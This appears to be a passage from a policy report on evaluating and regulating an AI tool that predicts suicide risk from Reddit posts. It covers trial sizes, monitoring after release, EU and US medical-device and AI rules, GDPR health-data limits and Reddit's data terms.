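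If the tool flags 59% of the people who would attempt suicide, and follow-up prevents a fifth of attempts among flagged patients, the yearly rate of attempts in the whole group would fall by about 12%, from 1.26% to 1.11%. The assumption about follow-up is optimistic given the trials above. Even so, a trial would need about 166,000 patients for a year, half with the tool and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

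They could instead run the tool on everyone and randomise only the patients it flags. That trial would need to screen about 93,000 patients to find about 28,000 who are flagged. However, it could not detect harm from false reassurance, because it would not compare unflagged patients with similar people whose clinicians had no tool. Randomising whole clinics would detect that harm but require even more patients, since people at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

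A trial among people at much higher risk is more realistic. If 10% of a group would attempt suicide within a year, as might be true of people who have recently left hospital, the first design would need about 19,000 patients. Simon and colleagues' trial was close to that size, so this is possible, but only with several large health systems and a cheap intervention.

### Monitoring after release

A tool that passed every test could still get worse once in use. Slang changes, people move to other platforms, and patients may write differently if they know a nurse might read their posts. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health services oversee AI after introducing it, found limited direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

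Clinics would have to pool their results for this monitoring, because a clinic with 5,000 patients would expect only about 63 suicide attempts and 10 deaths a year. It would need 19 months to record 100 attempts and ten years to record 100 deaths. Clinics would also need quicker warning signs, such as a sudden change in the share of patients flagged, and a named person with the authority to switch the tool off.

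### Medical device law and the AI Act

In the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as predicting, monitoring or treating disease. The nurse's monthly forecast would almost certainly qualify. A tool that helps forum moderators find posts might not, even if it used the same model.

Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III, the strictest class, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Because a missed warning could contribute to a death, there is a strong case for putting suicide prediction software in class III. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before it goes on sale. In December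 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the regulation, including how it classifies software.

An AI product that needs this kind of assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Its maker must manage risks, control the quality of the data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028. The duties did not yet apply in December 2026, but they probably will before a developer who starts testing now has finished.

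The United States also regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must work from medical information, advise a health professional rather than a patient or relative, and let the professional independently review the basis for its advice. A neural network that turns Reddit posts into a risk score would have difficulty meeting these conditions because a nurse cannot check how it weighed the posts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, so a developer would need to ask the agency about the specific product.

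If the exemption did not apply and the FDA had never authorised a similar device, the developer would probably use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA can also approve planned changes to a device in advance, which would suit a model that needs regular retraining. Neither the EU nor the United States requires a randomised trial for every such product, so approval alone would not show that patients benefit.

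### Health data and Reddit's terms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to information about a person's health. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2022 that this kind of protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A suicide risk score is therefore very likely to count as health data, even if none of the posts used to produce it mentions an illness.

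The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public", which a developer might argue includes open Reddit posts. This exception may well cover a post in which someone announces a diagnosis, but it is much harder to apply to a new prediction about suicide, which the person has never published. Other exceptions allow processing for healthcare and scientific research under certain conditions.

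Explicit consent is the safest basis for a clinical tool. Patients must be free to refuse without losing care and to withdraw consent later. The clinic would also need to assess the tool's effects on privacy before using it.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another organisation relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a clinic could not avoid the rule by having a nurse approve every alert without considering it.

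To use Reddit posts, a developer would need Reddit's express agreement even if patients consented. Reddit has tightened access since Lee and colleagues collected their posts. In 2025, its developer rules required permission for commercial use and for training models on its data. They also barred developers from inferring sensitive characteristics of users, such as their health, which a tool that predicts suicidality would do.

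For a one-off validation study, researchers could ask patients to download and donate their Reddit history. Monthly forecasts would require either a new download from each patient every month or continuing access through Reddit, which could withdraw it.
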